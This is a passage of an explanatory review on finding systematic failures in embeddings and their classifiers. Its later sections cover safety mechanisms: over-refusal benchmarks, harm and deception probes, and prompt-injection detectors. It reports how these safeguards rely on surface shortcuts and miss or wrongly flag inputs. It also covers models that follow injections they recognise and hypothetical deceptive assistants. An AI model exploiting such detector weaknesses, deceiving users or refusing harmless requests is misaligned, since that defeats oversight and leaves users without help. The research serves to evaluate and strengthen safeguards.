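The wording of the questions may also have contributed to the result for freedom. Jones and colleagues worded them to assume that a questionable action was acceptable ("Why is it okay for…"), so an edit in support of freedom may just have strengthened a one-sided defence. Anthropic also didn't use Mistral or Llama 3 to train Claude, so the experiment shows how a principle could have an unintended effect in this kind of training, but not that one did in Claude's.

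The examples involving humour are more convincing. Llama 3 had answered a question about people who want a healthy limb amputated because of a psychiatric condition. When it edited the answer to be humorous, it added a joke about "being a weirdo who wants to be a pirate". Mistral's "witty" edit of an answer about prison labour recommended the practice to employers as a bargain. Training a model on such edits would teach it to mock vulnerable people, regardless of how GPT-4 labelled the fault.

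### From "enthusiastic" to "dishonest"

The paper's most prominent example comes from the steering experiment. When Llama 3 wrote enthusiastic pieces, GPT-4 judged them more dishonest than the plain versions in 97 of 100 comparisons, judged the plain version more dishonest in two, and rated the two equal in one. The pairing of "enthusiastic" with "dishonest" also comes from the list based on GPT-4's labels and isn't among the 30 human-labelled pairs. The closest result among those 30 is for "quirky" writing, which was more dishonest 93% of the time.

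One prompt asked for an article about the James Webb Space Telescope's latest findings. Llama 3's plain article described the telescope's first images in general terms. Its enthusiastic article reported that the telescope had detected water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars, suggested that this could be a sign of life, and called it a major breakthrough. Jones and colleagues highlight this passage as evidence of dishonesty but don't check whether it is true. Astronomers have known about the water vapour since the 1960s, so the misleading part may be the excitement rather than the observation.

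The 97% is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged the enthusiastic text more dishonest than the plain one. It doesn't measure how dishonest either text was. One exaggerated sentence would be enough to decide a comparison, and so would an excited tone if GPT-4 treats tone as a sign of dishonesty. Llama 3 also had instructions to make each piece "maximally" enthusiastic, which encourages exaggeration more than an ordinary request would.

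Lively prose is dishonest only if it gives readers a false belief. Nobody would be misled by "Get ready to have your mind blown", but a reader might believe that a telescope had found signs of life on Mars. GPT-4's judgement doesn't distinguish lively phrasing from false claims. A researcher would have to list and check the factual claims in both articles to do that. The finding that "humorous" pieces are more "inaccurate" 100% of the time has the same problem, since readers don't expect a joke to be literally true.

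Other examples suggest that GPT-4 applied some labels very loosely. It judged a quirky article on data privacy harmful, though the paper prints only the headline, which is about your toaster watching you. It also judged a humorous article on traditional farming hateful, but the passage in the paper only pokes gentle fun at "Grandpa's" methods. GPT-4 had to say which text was more hateful or give no clear answer, so it may have rated even a mild joke as closer to hatred than a dry essay.

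Jones and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with those of people on 200 pairs of texts. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three annotators 84% of the time. Individual annotators agreed with the majority 91% of the time, which overstates their agreement because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority. When all three annotators agreed, GPT-4 agreed with them in 97% of cases. People confirmed 97% of TED's failures and GPT-4 confirmed 86%, so GPT-4 didn't inflate the success rate on these texts.

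This check covers only two pairs of terms, and Jones and colleagues don't report a separate one for "dishonest". It also can't show that GPT-4 is good at telling real failures from false alarms, because the sample had hardly any false alarms. If people chose the steered text 97% of the time, a judge that always chose it would have matched them more often than GPT-4 did.

### Evidence from questions with known answers

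Questions with checkable answers provide better evidence that style can affect truthfulness. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on conversations rewritten to sound warmer and more empathetic, then tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On average, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. When users stated a false belief, the difference was 11 points.

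Three of the models also went through the same training with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on a new style isn't enough by itself to cause the errors.

TED studies the effects of instructions, and training a model to be warm is a stronger intervention than instructing it to be warm. The preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), also describes a test closer to TED, in which two of the models were instructed to be warm through a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. When users stated false beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points with one model and 12 with the other, but the effect was generally smaller and less consistent than after training.

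These results make it more plausible that asking for enthusiasm could reduce honesty. They don't confirm it, because warmth differs from enthusiasm and answering a quiz question differs from writing an article. The models' wrong answers may come from a tendency not to contradict the user, and TED's writing tasks had no user to contradict.

### Humour and offence

The link between humour and offence has more direct support. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) had six open models complete 10,000 jokes from inoffensive openings. A program trained to predict how funny readers would find a joke scored jokes with stereotypes up to 10% higher and jokes with toxic content up to 20% higher, depending on the model that wrote them. Asking the models to imitate famous comedians increased the share of toxic jokes from 34.6% to 39.3%.

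Those shares come from a language model's ratings. A specialised classifier rated 70.9% of the ordinary jokes and 75.8% of the comedian-style ones as toxic. Imitating comedians adds about 5 points by both measures, but their estimates of how common toxic jokes are differ by 36 points. TED uses only one judge, so the direction of change it reports is probably more reliable than its labels for the texts. The shares are also likely to be higher than in everyday use, because Dogra and colleagues took their openings from jokes whose original punchlines contained stereotypes.

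### Side effects in newer models

Jones and colleagues tested two small models, released in 2023 and 2024, that are far behind current systems. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a replication on newer models. It tested eight, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

TED uses 13 style words that researchers often put in chatbot prompts, such as "friendly", "professional" and "expert". For each word, a model replied to the same messages with and without the instruction, at about the same length. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, then compared the replies on all 13 qualities. With so few words, TED could test every combination without using embeddings to select pairs, so its results also cover pairs that a similarity search would have skipped.

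Instructions often changed qualities of the reply that they didn't mention. On these other qualities, the rate at which the judge preferred the styled reply differed by 16.6 points on average from 50%, the rate that means no effect. The difference was at least 10 points for 59% of the pairs of instruction and quality. In everyday conversation, asking for a friendly reply made it less professional in six of the eight models. With the larger Gemma 4 model, the friendly reply was the more professional one only 16% of the time.

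Similarity between the words, measured with an OpenAI embedding model, explained only 13% of the variation in these effects. This supports TED's premise that an instruction's meaning is a poor guide to its side effects, so you have to examine the model's behaviour. The results also confirm that the effects depend on direction. In everyday conversation, "helpful" made replies more outgoing but "outgoing" made them less helpful, a difference that a symmetric measure like TED's can't represent.

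Cho and colleagues checked the judge by having GPT-5.5 repeat the comparisons for five of the models. The two judges agreed on only 76% of about 844,000 comparisons, but their average results for each pair of words had a correlation of 0.98. Averages over many prompts, like TED's success rates, therefore seem to depend little on which language model is the judge. The two judges could still share a bias, and the study has no human judgements to check for one.

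Cho and colleagues also have no data on what people expect. They count a change as a side effect if it goes against the similarity of the two words' embeddings, and they say this doesn't establish whether users would be surprised or harmed. For example, many people would expect a friendlier reply to be somewhat less professional. All 13 words name qualities a developer might want, so the study doesn't test whether newer models become dishonest or offensive when asked for enthusiasm or humour.

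Jones and colleagues proposed repairs but did not test them. One was to replace a word that has side effects, for instance by writing "energetic" instead of "enthusiastic". Another was to train the model on texts that are both enthusiastic and honest. Cho and colleagues tried this kind of training on six open models, using replies that combined the requested style with a correction for its side effect. It moved the affected quality 26.6 points in the right direction but weakened the requested style by 22.1 points. Asking for both qualities, as in "friendly but professional", worked better across all eight models, moving the affected quality 28.5 points in the right direction and weakening the requested style by 13.5.

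## Safety filters, refusals and deception detectors

Many safety mechanisms must distinguish between inputs that look alike. A mechanism that represents a dangerous request and a harmless one almost identically will tend to allow both or block both. The table shows what four kinds of mechanism need to distinguish.

| Mechanism | What represents the input | What it must tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | The filter's own classifier | An acceptable prompt and a similar one that breaks the rules |
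| Refusal | The language model's hidden states | A harmless request and a dangerous one with the same alarming words |
| Prompt-injection detector | A separate classifier, or a probe on the model's hidden states | Ordinary text in an email and an attacker's instruction |
| Deception detector | A probe on the model's hidden states | An honest reply and a lie in the same words |

Nobody appears to have run the corpus search on any of these mechanisms. Most of the evidence comes from matched pairs, which researchers write or generate so that two inputs share their wording or format but need different treatment. Matched pairs can confirm a suspected weakness, but they are unlikely to reveal one that nobody had thought of.

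### Content filters and who benefits from the search

Tong and colleagues used MultiMon's failure categories to find gaps in a commercial image service's text filter, and sent the company their results before publishing. The categories came from a search for inputs that CLIP confuses, so the test doesn't show which inputs the filter's own classifier confuses.

A tool that finds such gaps could help attackers as well as developers. Tong and colleagues give three reasons why it favours developers:

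- An attacker needs only one gap and gains little from finding more, while a developer has to find them all.
- A company that hosts a model can search its users' actual prompts, but attackers have only public text.
- Attackers find flaws eventually, so it is better to disclose them early than to rely on secrecy.

The first reason also favors attackers. An attacker who needs only one gap benefits from a tool that finds one quickly, and Tong and colleagues found many with less than ten minutes of manual work. Private prompts may not be much of an advantage either, since MultiMon found its 14 failures using two public collections of sentences.

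Early disclosure helps only if the developer can act on it. Tong and colleagues chose a hosted service partly because the company could update the model and withdraw the old version. Developers of open models can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The argument for early disclosure is therefore most convincing for hosted services whose developers run the search themselves and fix the failures they find.

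### Refusing harmless requests

A language model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that contain the same words. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this in *XSTest* with 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as questions that use words with two meanings and questions about video games. They made 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example from "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

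The models tested are now old, but the results show why a test needs both safe and unsafe prompts. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and nearly all of the unsafe ones. Mistral 7B fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but it fully refused just 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Mistral would have looked like the best model if the test had included only safe prompts.

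Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models are too sensitive to particular words. But refusing a safe prompt doesn't prove that a model has confused it with an unsafe one. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed a violent act in a safe context such as a game, though most of its replies showed that it had recognised the context. Removing the system prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, lowered its full refusal rate across all safe prompts from 38% to 14%. So at least some of these refusals came from how the model used the information, not from a failure to represent it.

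A refusal may come from the service around a model rather than from the model itself. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave the same biology prompts to 18 frontier models and found refusal rates that differed by up to 94.5 percentage points. Most of the spread came from Anthropic's service, where nearly all strict refusals carried the same reason code. *RefusalBench* attributes the difference more to how users access the models than to the models' weights. An evaluator would therefore have to identify which component is refusing before working out what an encoder confuses.

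*RefusalBench* recommends reporting how well a model separates prompts at different levels of risk, in addition to its overall refusal rate. But a model could separate them by vocabulary alone unless prompts at different levels share their wording. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) controls for subject matter by generating two prompts on each topic. One asks for facts or history, and the other for something like propaganda or incitement. The paper uses these pairs to train models which requests to answer and which to refuse.

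### Probes for harmful requests

Some proposed safeguards detect harmful requests by applying a probe to a language model's hidden states. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new requests from the same datasets.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites correctly. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless rewrites to remove the form of the original requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the form of harmful requests more than their content. They also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful.

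A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, so high accuracy on those datasets is little evidence that a detector represents harm. The same problem weakens Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the language models understand harmfulness even though the probes don't. They based it on asking the models directly whether requests were harmful, which the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. But the questions covered the original requests, not the harmless rewrites, so we don't know whether the models can tell the matched pairs apart.

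The training data for the probes had no harmless requests written in the form of harmful ones, so a probe could do well on it by relying on form. The probes' failure therefore doesn't show that the hidden states lack information separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate representations

The result of a probe or a similarity search can also depend on which hidden state it uses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting markers after the instruction.

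The model's representations of harmful requests it had accepted were closer to those of other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those of accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model had refused showed the opposite pattern. A model can therefore comply with a request it represents as harmful, or refuse one it represents as harmless.

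A corpus search could give different results at the end of the instruction and at the end of the prompt. Suppose a model refuses both a dangerous request and a harmless one. Their hidden states might be clearly different at the end of the instruction but nearly identical at the end of the prompt, where they reflect the decision to refuse. A search at the end of the prompt would flag the pair, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model can't distinguish the dangerous request from the harmless one.

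To test whether the two representations have different effects, Zhao and colleagues calculated a "harmfulness direction", the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless instructions. After harmless instructions, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding a separate "refusal direction" generally left it at "No".

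The second result is harder to interpret because "No" can also be a way of refusing. When a reader raised this on the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the reply was that the refusal direction may work by directly producing words of refusal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged.

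Later work supports the distinction. *HARC* (2026) reports the same structure in five model families, and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds that the two representations are "partially distinct" in attacks spread over several messages.

Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness representation. With the Qwen2 model, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But they grouped instructions by harmfulness without matching their wording, so vocabulary may explain some of the separation between harmful and harmless instructions. Harmless requests that a model refuses still fell on the harmless side, even though they probably contain alarming words, which suggests that vocabulary isn't the whole explanation. Running Latent Guard on Wang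 and colleagues' rewrites would test this directly.

### False alarms from prompt-injection detectors

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in material a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model do something its user didn't ask for. Detectors are meant to catch these instructions before the model acts on them. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three words common in attacks, such as "ignore". Four open detectors classified fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly. But NotInject has no matched attacks, so a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score.

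To reduce these false alarms in their own detector, Li and Liu used a method similar to a corpus search. They ran each token in the detector's vocabulary through it separately. A single token can't be an attack, so every flag was an error, which they could identify without labels or a reference. They then trained the detector on 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens. The method automatically finds oversensitivity to individual words, but not mistakes that depend on how words combine.

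Newer safety classifiers often do well on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two produced no false alarms, but the false-alarm rate of another, Granite, rose from 1.77% on prompts with one trigger word to 10.62% on prompts with three.

Tests on trigger words don't predict how a detector will behave inside an agent, though. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on harmless outputs from agents' tools. PIGuard, which gives the same scores as Li and Liu's detector, flagged 29.5% of the outputs from AgentDojo, a simulation of tasks such as banking and office work, including the message "Password updated." Other detectors flagged none. Liu concludes that detectors work best on inputs whose form resembles their training data. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) likewise found that defences rely on an instruction's position,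 trigger words and topic.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) ran the most thorough matched test in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They trained probes on the hidden states of six open models working as agents in AgentDojo. For each attack in the test, they created other versions of the same moment in the same task. The table shows the median share of cases the probes flagged. The first two result columns are for applications the probes had seen in training.

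| Test case | Standard training | Matched training | Matched training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's request in plain text (should be flagged) | 98% | 96% | 58% |
| Same moment without the attack | 80% | 17% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 15% |

These false alarms did not show up in the usual evaluation because it compares attacks with other moments in the same conversations. Attacks tend to come at predictable points and make the text longer, so a classifier that used only position and length scored 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had seen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

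For matched training, Kale and Vishwanath added harmless versions of the attacks to the training data. They also used a slightly different linear classifier, but when trained on the standard data, it still flagged 95% of the harmless notices in the attack's format. The improvement on those notices therefore came almost entirely from the new data. The hidden states must already have contained much of the information needed to separate attacks from harmless text, but the standard probes did not use it.

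In new applications, the probes with matched training missed 42% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 5% for the standard probes. Each kind of training example corrected mainly the shortcut it targeted. Adding the same moments without attacks cut false alarms on such moments from 57% to 22%, but cut false alarms on harmless notices in the attack's format only from 96% to 89%. Developers can create matched examples only for shortcuts they already suspect. A corpus search could help by finding harmless texts that are unusually close to attacks in the hidden states a probe reads.

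Detecting an injection also doesn't ensure that a model will ignore it. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged that injection in a separate detection test. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five internal signals on successful attacks, unsuccessful attacks and 1,000 harmless controls. In a Qwen model, a signal based on attention separated successful attacks from the controls with a score of 0.949, and unsuccessful attacks with a score of 0.691. A probe trained to detect injections scored 0.637 on successful attacks and 0.898 on unsuccessful ones. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a detector should recognise an attack or predict whether it will work.

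### Whether instructions and data are inseparable

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that language models can't reliably separate instructions from data because both start out as the same kind of vector. They present this as a theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* and conclude that no defence that works only within these shared representations can guarantee perfect protection against prompt injection.

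Their argument starts with individual tokens. Each token has one initial embedding, so "send" has the same embedding in a developer's instructions as in an attacker's email. If a classifier has to guess from a representation whether the text is trusted, and the two sources are equally common, its lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e=\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. With a TV of 0.9, for example, even the best classifier would be wrong 5% of the time.

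Pant and colleagues prove that the distributions overlap for initial token embeddings, but they only assume it for representations in context. Overlap in the initial embeddings doesn't guarantee overlap later, because the model combines each token with its context, and "send" can then have very different representations in the two places. Similarly, "bites" has the same initial embedding in "the snake bites the tiger" and "the tiger bites the snake", but a model can still tell the sentences apart.

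Its own measurements show more separation in context. In Llama 3.1 8B, the distance between the representations of system prompts and user messages was 0.61 at the initial embeddings, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last layer measured. This distance isn't TV, so it doesn't measure how much the distributions overlap. The two sets of texts also differ in subject and style, so the model might separate them without representing which source is trusted. The injectivity theorem for language models doesn't settle the question either, because it allows different prompts to have nearly identical hidden states.

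Another part of the argument, which doesn't depend on overlap, is that an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways and training can cover only some of them. Correct behaviour in training therefore doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on every new phrasing, which is a sound reason not to rely on training alone. However, the proof concludes that the behaviour fails, which doesn't follow from the lack of a guarantee. A model could handle a new phrasing correctly without anyone having proved that it would.

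Experiments provide better evidence of confusion in context. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on identical text under different role labels. They found that the probes could detect the labels from the models' representations, but that the models represented text that sounded like a user's message largely as a user's message, even when it was labelled as tool output.

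*ASIDE* (2025) rotates the initial embeddings of tokens that the developer has marked as data, so that data and instructions no longer share embeddings. Of the angles tested with Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees worked best, scoring 71.4% on a test of how well the model keeps the two apart. The model evidently still confuses them in some cases, so shared embeddings are unlikely to be the only cause.

### Deception detectors

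Deception is harder to test with matched pairs because the same words can be honest or deceptive. Suppose a phone shop's AI assistant tells a customer that a repair will take two weeks. The reply is honest if the schedule shows two weeks, and mistaken if the assistant misread the schedule. It is deceptive if the assistant correctly read that the repair takes two days but said two weeks to sell the customer a new phone.

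An encoder that receives only the reply gives all three cases the same embedding. A probe on the assistant's hidden states has more information, because those states also depend on the conversation and the schedule. But the hidden states could differ only because the schedules differ, not because of deception.

Kale and Vishwanath cite a 2025 finding by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that a deception probe fired on conversations related to deception even when the model's response was honest. Injection detectors similarly raise false alarms on harmless text that contains trigger words. Some researchers train truth probes on statements paired with their negations, which controls for subject matter. But the statements in each pair differ in truth rather than honesty, and a speaker who believes a false statement isn't lying.

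A good matched test would keep the reply fixed and change as little of the context as possible. It would need lies, honest mistakes and honest replies, including some honest replies in conversations about deception. A detector would pass only if it flagged the lies and nothing else.

A corpus search would also need a reference that can label deception. MultiMon's reference checks whether two captions differ in meaning, but an honest reply and a lie can mean the same thing. A person or language model reading the conversation might notice that the reply contradicts the schedule, but often couldn't tell a lie from a mistake. GPT-4's judgements of dishonesty in TED also didn't separate false claims from a lively tone, which is a problem even when intent doesn't matter.

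Researchers can get reliable labels by instructing a model to lie, but then every deceptive example contains such an instruction. A probe could learn to detect the instruction rather than the deception, much as injection probes learned the position and format of attacks. It might then miss a model that deceives without being told to, which is probably the case that matters most for safety.

Deceptive replies are also likely to be rare in ordinary conversations. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a corpus the size of MS-COCO, with 616,767 texts, would contain about 62 deceptive replies. A reference that wrongly labelled 1% of honest replies as deceptive would add about 6,200 false examples, roughly 100 for every real one. A language model asked to find patterns in the results would mostly describe the reference's mistakes.

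## What the search misses and what it wrongly flags

A reference that makes occasional mistakes could ruin a search for deception. MultiMon, MMVP and TED have milder versions of the same problem. Their results depend on the corpus, the reference, the rule for selecting pairs, and who names the categories.

| | MultiMon | MMVP | TED (side effects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Sentences from MS-COCO and SNLI | Images from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics | Lists of 210 and 132 phrases |
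| Reference | DistilRoBERTa | DINOv2, then people | People or GPT-4 |
| Selection rule | Reference similarity below 0.7, then the 150 highest CLIP similarities | CLIP similarity above 0.95 and DINOv2 similarity below 0.6 | Similarity of at least 0.93 (Mistral) or 0.98 (Llama 3), and a label of "unexpected" |
| Who names the categories | A language model, from the pairs | GPT-4, from questions that people wrote | Nobody, since each failure is a pair of phrases |

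The search can only flag a pair if both members are in the corpus. MultiMon's ranking returns 150 pairs even for an encoder with no serious fault. A search that uses fixed limits instead can return nothing, but that may only mean the limits didn't suit the encoder.

### Blind spots that the target and reference share

The search flags a pair only if the reference separates two inputs that the target confuses, so it misses every pair that both encoders confuse. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pairs of captions that differ in a negation. The target confuses 600 of them, and the reference also confuses 480 of those. The search can flag only the other 120, a fifth of the target's errors.

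Those 120 pairs may be enough to reveal the category, but they aren't a fair sample of it. The reference separated them, so many probably differ in more than the word "not". If the reference confused 99% of the 600 pairs, only six would remain, and they might not be among the 150 pairs that MultiMon keeps across all kinds of confusion.

MultiMon's low limit on DistilRoBERTa similarity keeps out paraphrases, but it probably also excludes many pairs of captions that do differ. MS-COCO contains many paraphrases because it has about five captions for each of its 123,287 photographs, which makes about 1.2 million pairs that describe the same picture. Tong and colleagues' annotators judged most of MultiMon's new pairs visually different even at high DistilRoBERTa similarity, so a score above 0.7 is weak evidence that two captions mean the same thing. But GPT-4 wrote those pairs to differ, so they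 don't show how many of the excluded MS-COCO pairs differ visually.

The search may be especially likely to miss plain negations. Five sentence encoders in Cao's test gave a headline and its negation similarities of 0.93 to 0.96. If DistilRoBERTa scores negations similarly, a similarity limit of 0.7 removes nearly every pair that differs only in a "not". The negation pairs that MultiMon did find would then also differ in other ways.

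Encoders often have the same weaknesses. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tests whether image encoders can pick the odd one out of four views by choosing the view least similar to the others. Nine versions of CLIP and four vision transformers from another family all scored between 19.0% and 21.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. All 13 did worst on a change labelled "Swap", scoring 5.0% to 9.9%. If one of these encoders were the reference for another, the search would probably miss many pairs that differ only by this change. MultiMon also found failures involving negation, homonyms and semantic roles in the text encoders of both CLIP and T5. The failures that most encoders share are the hardest to find by comparing encoders, and they affect the most downstream systems.

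A reference trained differently from the target helps, which is the reason to use DINOv2 to check CLIP. An evaluator could also use several references and keep a pair if any of them separates the two inputs. With two references that each confuse 80% of the target's errors, the search could find 36% of those errors if the references fail independently ($1-0.8^2$), but only 20% if they fail on the same pairs. Each added reference also adds its own false flags.

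### Differences that don't matter to the user

A reference can also separate inputs that the target is right to treat alike. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found abstract concepts in CLIP and style-specific features in DINOv2. DINOv2 might therefore separate a photograph of a bridge from a painting of one, and the search would flag the pair if CLIP placed the two close together. That flag would be wrong for someone looking for pictures of bridges, who would want the two close together.

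Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025) found in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* that DINOv2 grouped photographs of dogs mainly by breed, while CLIP grouped them by the animals' gestures. A search for images that CLIP confuses could therefore flag two breeds in the same pose. That confusion matters for identifying breeds but not for counting dogs.

The people who wrote MMVP's questions could leave out pairs with no important difference. *Eyes Wide Shut?* doesn't report how many they left out, so the share of false flags among CLIP-blind pairs is unknown. MultiMon has no such check between scraping and naming. The only indication of its false flags came later, when annotators marked roughly 9% of new prompts as visually identical. Their instructions gave "A nice house" and "A lovely house" as an example of such a pair.

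### People and language models as references

People can judge directly whether a difference matters, but they can't replace the reference encoder on a large corpus. Jones and colleagues advertised 7 cents an answer. At that rate, judging each of MS-COCO's 190 billion caption pairs once would cost about $13 billion, while judging each of MultiMon's top 150 pairs three times would cost about $32. People who check only the top pairs can remove false flags, but they can't recover pairs that the reference encoder has already excluded.

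Human labels miss failures too. TED counted a label only if all three workers agreed. If each worker independently recognised an unexpected change 90% of the time, this rule would miss about 27% of such changes. The workers' judgments also weren't fully independent of the models under test, because one of the two, Llama 3 8B, wrote the definitions of the phrases shown with each question. A definition that reflected the model's own odd use of a word could have made a side effect seem normal.

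A language model is cheap enough to use for labelling every pair of phrases, but Jones and colleagues found that GPT-4 wasn't accurate enough to sort them into three classes. They instead asked it two yes/no questions, one for each kind of failure, and worded each to favour the answer that would produce fewer false flags. Some labels were still doubtful. The list of Mistral's failures based on GPT-4's labels included "provocative" edits that made text more aggressive and "passionate" edits that made it more forceful, though many people would expect both changes.

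TED's success rate can't reveal such mistakes, because it measures whether the model's writing changed as predicted, not whether the change would surprise anyone. The rate was 95% for the "provocative" pair and 100% for the "passionate" one. The average success rates also don't consistently favour either reference. For side effects, human labels gave higher averages with Llama 3, and GPT-4's labels did with Mistral.

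### Why thresholds don't carry over between encoders

A similarity of 0.88 can mean different things in two encoders. One reason is that many encoders crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated inputs point in roughly the same direction. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a part of length $c$ that all inputs share and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. If the individual parts of two inputs have a cosine similarity of $s$, the full embeddings have a similarity of

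$$\cos=\frac{c^2+s}{c^2+1}$$

Unrelated inputs ($s=0$) score 0 without a shared part, but 0.8 with $c=2$. With $c=2$, a threshold of 0.88 selects any pair whose individual parts have a similarity of at least 0.40, whereas without a shared part that similarity must be at least 0.88. Both encoders rank the pairs in the same order, but the same threshold selects far more pairs from the encoder with the shared part.

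Training can also leave the similarities partly arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves this for some linear models that use the dot product of a user's embedding and an item's embedding to predict which items the user will like. Multiplying one dimension of every item's embedding by 3 and dividing the same dimension of every user's embedding by 3 leaves the predictions unchanged. But two items with embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0, become $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, with a similarity of 0.8. Under one form of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, both versions have the same training loss. In an extreme case, a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a similarity of 0.

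The proof doesn't cover networks like CLIP, although Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep models. They suggest training on cosine similarity as a remedy. CLIP is trained this way, but only to compare images with captions, while MultiMon compares captions with each other.

Even within one encoder, the same threshold may mean different things for different inputs. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared BERT's word similarities with human judgements and found that cosine underestimates the similarity of frequent words. If this also holds for whole sentences, a reference encoder would wrongly treat some paraphrases made of common words as different in meaning, and a target encoder would seem to confuse such sentences less than it does.

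Small changes in the threshold can also change which categories look serious. MultiMon's new "near synonyms" pairs had an average CLIP similarity of 0.887, with a standard deviation of 0.056. If the scores followed a bell curve, raising the threshold from 0.88 to 0.92 would lower the success rate from about 55% to 28%. (The actual rate at 0.88 was 65.9%, so the curve is only a rough fit.) For negation, with an average of 0.952 and a standard deviation of 0.019, the same change would lower the rate only from nearly 100% to 95%.

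An evaluator could compare encoders more fairly by using ranks instead of raw scores, for instance by taking the 0.001% of pairs that each encoder scores highest. This corrects for crowding but not for the problem with frequent words. It also selects the same number of pairs from a good encoder as from a bad one, so people still need to check how many are real failures.

### Testing the named categories

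A language model can find a plausible pattern in almost any list of pairs. Tong and colleagues report that theirs always produced a list of systematic failures, even from their baseline's random caption pairs, though far fewer of the new pairs generated from that list led to wrong images.

A category name is a hypothesis that needs testing on pairs that weren't used to generate it. The scraped pairs can't serve as the test because they come from the extreme end of billions of comparisons, and their high similarity may depend on wording they happen to share. When MultiMon generated new pairs from its descriptions, three of GPT-4's 14 categories had success rates below 50%, and the names alone didn't indicate which ones would fail.

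MMVP's categories have been tested less rigorously, because most of the pairs in MMVP-VLM came from the same search as the categories. The benchmark doesn't measure how often CLIP would confuse new images that differ in, say, viewpoint.

A stricter test of a category would have one language model name it and a different one write the new pairs. People would remove pairs whose two inputs mean the same thing. Each remaining pair would have a control with a harmless edit of similar size, to separate the effect of the named cause from that of word overlap. More pairs would also reduce the sampling error, which is about 11 points either way for a 41.5% success rate on MultiMon's 82 pairs.

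### Measuring recall with planted failures

Recall is the share of all existing failures that a search finds. None of the three studies measured it, because nobody has a complete list of the failures in CLIP, Mistral or Llama 3. A success rate doesn't measure recall, since a search could find only one of a hundred existing failures and still have a success rate of 100%.

Agreement between language models doesn't help much either. All 11 failures on Claude's list have a counterpart among GPT-4's 14. For two independent samples, the standard estimate of the total is the product of their sizes divided by the overlap. Here that is $14\times11/11=14$, which would mean GPT-4 had found every failure. But the two lists aren't independent, because both models were given the same scraped pairs, and neither could find a failure that the scraping had missed.

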